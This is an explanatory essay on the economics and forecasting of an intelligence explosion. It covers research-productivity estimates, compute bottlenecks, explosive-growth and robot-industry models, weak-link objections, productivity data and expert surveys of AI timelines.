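*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known data on research returns. It found that American research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting increase in the rate of economic growth, and that research productivity had halved roughly every 13 years. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

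This sounds like evidence against an intelligence explosion, but for chips it points the other way. The useful number is how many times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. When growth is steady, that number equals λ ÷ (1 − φ), which is more than 1 exactly when φ + λ is. From 1971 to 2014:

- research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings
- the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times
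- 21.5 ÷ 4.2 = about 5 doublings of technology per doubling of effort

If chips had designed their own successors, and research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated sharply. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimate corresponds to about a third of a doubling, well below the threshold. Research got harder in both cases, but chips improved enough to make up for it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can speed up even as each advance takes more work, because more people can work in parallel and shared methods save them from repeating others' work.

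In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimate the same number for AI software. Their central value is about 1.2, just above the threshold, but their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Allowing for other uncertainties, they give about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The later speed-ups in *AI 2027* are far greater than tenfold.

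Davidson has also raised the possibility of a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. If that means effective compute, which has been growing about tenfold a year, the leap would equal three years of progress at that rate. The article also mentions interviews in which AI researchers estimated the speed-up from automation at between 2 and 20 times.

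### Whether compute limits AI research

All these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs experiments as well as thinking. If a company can't replace experiments with more thought, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily companies switch between researchers and computing power when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, plentiful AI researchers could make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, whichever input is scarcer eventually limits progress.

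The two versions of the analysis gave opposite answers. The elasticity was about 2.6 when all research computing was counted equally, but about zero when the measure was the number of experiments near the size of the leading models that a company could run. The second version makes sense if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, since useful experiments then need more computing with every generation. The data cover only four companies over one decade, so the choice between the two versions depends more on how AI research works than on statistics.

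Other evidence suggests that companies value experiments highly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the rest into experiments and other runs that produced no released model. They also cite a finding that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

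If better algorithms help mainly when models get bigger, an AI company with a fixed set of computers could run out of ways to use its own discoveries. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. If their hardware had been fixed, they might have looked for different methods.

A direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive, and suggest that companies could start by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

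### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking only how much each gain in AI's ability adds to research effort, whatever the reason. They split the feedback into three steps and multiply them. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of ability × extra ability from better algorithms > 1

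They put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which models gain about 6.5 points each time effective compute rises 2.7-fold. The middle term must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

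Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with a rough estimate of the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to about 9% per point over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The true figure is probably lower, because staff tend to overrate AI's help and research depends on more than labour. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

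That conclusion is fragile. Their paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold moves a lot depending on which one goes into the formula. The following table keeps their assumption that research effort triples each year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
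| 3 times (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But the threshold may also be higher than 15%. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return on that effort is lower than in the table.

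An average over 16 points also hides recent changes. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and October 2026. If ability rose by five points in those four months, the usual pace for leading models, the gain was 15% per point; if it rose by ten, because Anthropic was improving twice as fast, the gain was 7%. Informal staff polls can't settle a question this sensitive to small differences.

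Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose two parts use equal amounts of computing. If AI makes one part infinitely efficient but can't improve the other, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. They also think AI's progress may accelerate on narrow, easily checked tasks, such as optimising code, while remaining slower on the rest of the economy's work.

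Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and estimates that the feedback would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Both estimates put AI below the threshold, but a gap of 1.7 times could close within a few generations of models.

Naam argues that diminishing returns affect every step, so they would remain even if AI did all the research. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he adds that running many agents in parallel helps them finish more problems but does little to help them solve harder ones. He does expect AI to become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

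The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is one of those fields. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and never stops, so each automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work a week. AI research resembles mathematics in that many experiments have clear scores. But testing whether a new training method works on a large model can take weeks of expensive computing, while a proof takes seconds to check.

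Neither Naam nor Cunningham and colleagues seem to have responded to METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cunningham works at METR, which had said in a July note on the same research (METR 2026) that it couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. The November finding doesn't contradict his calculation, because AI can double the pace of progress without making it self-sustaining. Anthropic was also adding staff and computers that year, while the threshold for self-sustaining progress assumes that those stop growing. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, some critics of METR's report make the related point that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities.

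### Growth above 30% a year

A company that earns more from better AI can buy more computers, which gives it another way to speed up progress. The same loop could run through the whole economy. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson defined explosive growth as the world economy growing more than 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate. At 30%, the economy doubles every 2.6 years and grows almost 14-fold in a decade.

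Doubling both workers and machines can roughly double output, and better ideas raise it further. Today, extra output can pay for more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots could do people's jobs, extra output could pay for more of them too. This larger workforce would also find more ideas, so growth could lead to faster growth, much as in the equation for AI research.

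Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined this argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident in it.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) simulates an economy that divides its output each year between consumption and investment, including investment in computers. More effective compute automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for still more computers. GATE can produce growth far faster than any in history, but its users have to specify how much effective compute would automate all human work. Nobody knows that number, so the model is more useful for seeing what different assumptions imply than for predicting a date.

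### Robots that build robots

Software can spread in hours, but most of what people consume is physical or needs someone to be present. Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) how quickly physical production could grow. They expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. With current physical technology, robots and their factories could double in number about once a year.
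3. Very small machines build almost anything, and could eventually copy themselves within days or weeks.

Doubling every year would multiply the number of robots by about a thousand in a decade. By a rough estimate, today's capital could not grow that fast. The world's buildings, machines and other capital are worth around three years of output, so each dollar of capital produces about 33 cents a year. Even if people reinvested all of that output, the stock would grow by only about 33% a year, before allowing for wear. Capital would have to be about three times as productive to double in a year.

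That may be possible for factories. Many run only one 40-hour shift a week, and robots could run them for all 168 hours. Much of the world's capital is housing and roads, which a robot economy could leave as they are at first. But new factories need mines, power lines and permission to build, and local opposition can block them. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled after such opposition in the first three months of 2026. The third stage depends on machines like Drexler's, which nobody has built.

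### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, sets out the main economic objection to explosive growth. Production usually requires many different tasks, and a large surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. An economy with unlimited software still needs people to repair its pipes. As AI makes some tasks cheap, the tasks it can't do take up a growing share of spending and limit how fast the economy can grow.

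A simple version of their model treats the economy like a drug trial, in which speeding up one stage leaves the others as slow as before. If AI does a share s of all tasks instantly and at no cost, and people go on doing the rest as they do now:

output = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

- half of tasks automated: 1 ÷ 0.5 = twice today's output
- 90% automated: 1 ÷ 0.1 = ten times today's output

If AI became infinitely good at half of everything people do, and the gains were spread over a decade, it would add only about 7% a year to growth. Growth of 30% a year for ten years would require automating 93% of tasks.

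The first reply is that people would move to tasks AI hadn't taken over. If everyone whose work was automated did this, each remaining task would have more workers, and output in this model would be multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − s)². Automating half of all tasks would then quadruple output, and automating 73% would be enough for a decade of 30% annual growth. This is too optimistic in the short run, since an accountant would need time to retrain as a nurse.

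Another reply is that economies can bypass a weak link. Railways made most drivers of horse-drawn coaches unnecessary without automating their work. A superintelligence might likewise redesign a product to remove a step that robots can't easily do.

The most direct reply to the weak-link argument is that a superintelligence could, by definition, do almost all thinking tasks, and with good enough robots, physical ones too. The argument is therefore strongest against projections that go straight from today's uneven AI to explosive growth. It applies to full automation only if some tasks have to stay with people for reasons other than AI's ability, such as laws that require a human judge or customers who want a human carer.

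### Measured productivity growth

So far, AI has had little visible effect on the economy as a whole. American output per hour worked has grown by about 2% a year on average since the 1940s. In the third quarter of 2025, it was 1.9% higher than a year earlier, according to the first official estimate. The same release put growth within that quarter at an annual rate of 4.9%, but quarterly figures vary too much for one to indicate a new trend. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a 2026 essay in Noah Smith's newsletter, called recent productivity growth "decently robust" but "nothing really amazing".

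In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year.

These figures may miss some benefits. People get value from free or cheap chatbots that doesn't appear in economic output, and another study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found this value to be substantially larger than what the companies earn. New technologies can also take effect in bursts. Smith's newsletter cites research on electrification, which found that adoption brought rapid gains in one place after another once it became worth the cost.

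The weak-link model itself predicts little growth at first. If AI doubled people's productivity at a tenth of all tasks:

1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 2) = 1.05 times today's output

Over five years that adds 1% a year, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary boom. Growth of 2% is therefore compatible with a later explosion, but we would also expect it if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A better early sign would be rising output in the industries that use AI most, without a matching rise in employment or hours worked.

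## What surveyed experts and forecasters expect

Ordinary productivity growth is compatible with very different forecasts about AI, so some researchers have asked experts what they expect. Most surveys ask only when AI will match people, but a few also ask how soon after that it would far surpass them. The answers are opinions about systems that don't exist. AI researchers know how current models are built, but few have any practice at forecasting.

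### From human level to superintelligence

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to AGI. They asked respondents to assume that such AI would exist one day, and to give the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that day, and within 30 years.

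| Group | Answered | Response rate | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

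The overall figure of 75% depends heavily on who answered. People who go to AGI conferences tend to think AGI is achievable, and they were also the most willing to respond. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the most-cited authors, and their median answer was only 50%.

Müller and Bostrom summarised the result as experts expecting superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. That is easy to mistake for a forecast that superintelligence will arrive. The most-cited authors gave human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by 2050, so for someone who gave the median answer to both questions:

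- 50% × 50% = 25% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and superintelligence within 30 years of it

The total chance of superintelligence by 2080 would be somewhat higher, because human-level AI could arrive after 2050 and improve quickly.

Respondents also disagreed widely. Their answers for the 30-year horizon had a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 35 points, the same spread as if half had said 27% and the other half 97%.

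### Vastly better, or vastly cheaper

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its definition of "high-level machine intelligence" is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such a system would be close to superintelligence on the less demanding definitions.

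The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked how likely machines were to become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level. The median answer was 10%. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median answer for within 30 years was 60%. But the question defined "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Machines only slightly better than people would count if they cost a hundredth as much, so the 60% isn't quite a probability of superintelligence.

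The same respondents gave an 80% chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up the world's technological progress (for example, tenfold) within those 30 years. Since this is higher than the 60% chance they gave for vastly better machines, many of them apparently thought such a speed-up wouldn't require machines that good.

Another question asked about the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2022, 54% of respondents gave this argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct, compared with 51% in 2016. Opinion hardly changed even though AI improved a great deal in those six years. This may be because the improvements provided little evidence about whether the feedback would be strong enough, which is also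 where the economic models disagree.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with researchers from leading AI companies and others who had published on AI that improves itself. They were divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

### Every task or every job

AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024, but the results only came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The 2023 results are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

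| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance that machines beat people at every task | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2140 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The last two columns should be nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every job. Yet researchers who considered occupations gave a date 56 years later than those who considered tasks. The gap has narrowed from over a century in 2022, but Portfolio reports that the survey team still can't fully explain it. Perhaps people who imagine a particular job, such as a surgeon's or a judge's, think of more things that could go wrong.

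News reports usually quote the earlier date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyzes the data and recommends combining the two questions and showing how widely the answers vary. It also finds that the combined result changes a lot if analysts use the median forecast instead of the mean, and expresses very little confidence about which is better.

Wording can matter even more for rare events. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions an experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction. Some participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the same form. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of other participants. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, says that as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once.

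Grace's team tries to get a fair sample by writing to researchers individually, paying them and not mentioning risk in the invitation. The surveys are therefore good evidence of what published researchers think, though people at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Fair sampling doesn't make the researchers' forecasts accurate, and Grace herself sees little reason to consider them highly reliable.

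### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026.

The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same article gives a different threshold, top human performance on most such tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters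 also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is therefore not when the experts think AGI is as likely as not to exist. Multiplying the median answers gives a rough idea of the overall chances:

- by 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%

On these figures, the chance passes 50% in the late 2050s, about 30 years later than the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. However, the institute's definition also requires AI to outperform lawyers, accountants and all other desk workers.

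The panel also considered a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. These abilities are among the main projections about superintelligence, but the scenario places them much earlier than most of the panel expects AGI.

The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario happening, but later corrected the report, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains. Every expert could make this prediction while being certain that the scenario would not come true. The closest match also doesn't have to be exact, so a panelist could choose "rapid" in a world without any new cures for cancer.

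Economists and other experts expected American economic growth to rise to only about 4% a year if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. That is far below the 30% that Davidson calls explosive.

The institute's panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts put the chance that AI would be comparable to electricity at 35%, to agriculture at 24%, and to the rise of humans at 11%. The superforecasters' answers were almost the same. So many people who expect AGI around the middle of the century still see a real chance of enormous effects before then.

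### A poll in October 2026

Few surveys have asked directly about superintelligence since AI began to make major mathematical discoveries. In one exception, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes the poll, which ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on Anthropic.

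The poll defined superintelligence as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. About 6% of respondents thought it already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it could take more than 25 years. More respondents (22%) thought AGI already existed, but 52% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

The poll also asked about AI that helps build a better version of itself, which can then repeat the process with little human involvement. Of the respondents, 26% thought this already existed. Yet Amodei, who has access to Anthropic's unreleased models, wrote almost two months later that AI could not yet build its own successor. Some respondents may have counted AI that only helps researchers write code. The poll also had only 103 answers, so 6% is six people, and the percentages could easily be off by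 several points.

### How earlier answers turned out

Experts have often underestimated AI progress. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41% of 123 participants thought it would take more than 50 years before machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Only 7% expected it within 25 years. That period ends in 2031, and far more than 7% of experts would probably now consider it possible by then.

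However, opinion has not moved steadily in one direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included some of the researchers who had answered in 2016. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved later, from 2062 to 2076, only a few years before ChatGPT came out. Despite three more years of progress, their new forecast was no closer to later forecasts than their old one.

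Predictions about particular tasks can be checked sooner. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and to translate languages about as well as an amateur by 2024. Chatbots could write such essays by the end of 2022, and the translation forecast was roughly right. Grace and her colleagues think the researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast such milestones fairly well, according to Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*. But the same article reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take more than a decade to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis about three years later, though with a mathematician's guidance.

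The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also been too cautious about benchmarks. In spring 2026, it forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

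The panel's longer forecast looks more cautious still. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030. Extending the trend from 1.5 hours gives a much earlier date:

- 8 ÷ 1.5 = 5.3, or 2.4 doublings
- 2.4 × 4 months = about 10 months, or February 2027
- 2.4 × 196 days = about 16 months, or August 2027

The experts therefore expected progress to slow sharply, even compared with METR's long-run trend since 2019. Superforecasters expected a smaller slowdown and predicted 2028, while the public's median was 2037.

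The panel could still be right about AGI even though it underestimated progress on benchmarks. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and a system could complete eight-hour software tasks long before it outperformed good professionals in every office job.
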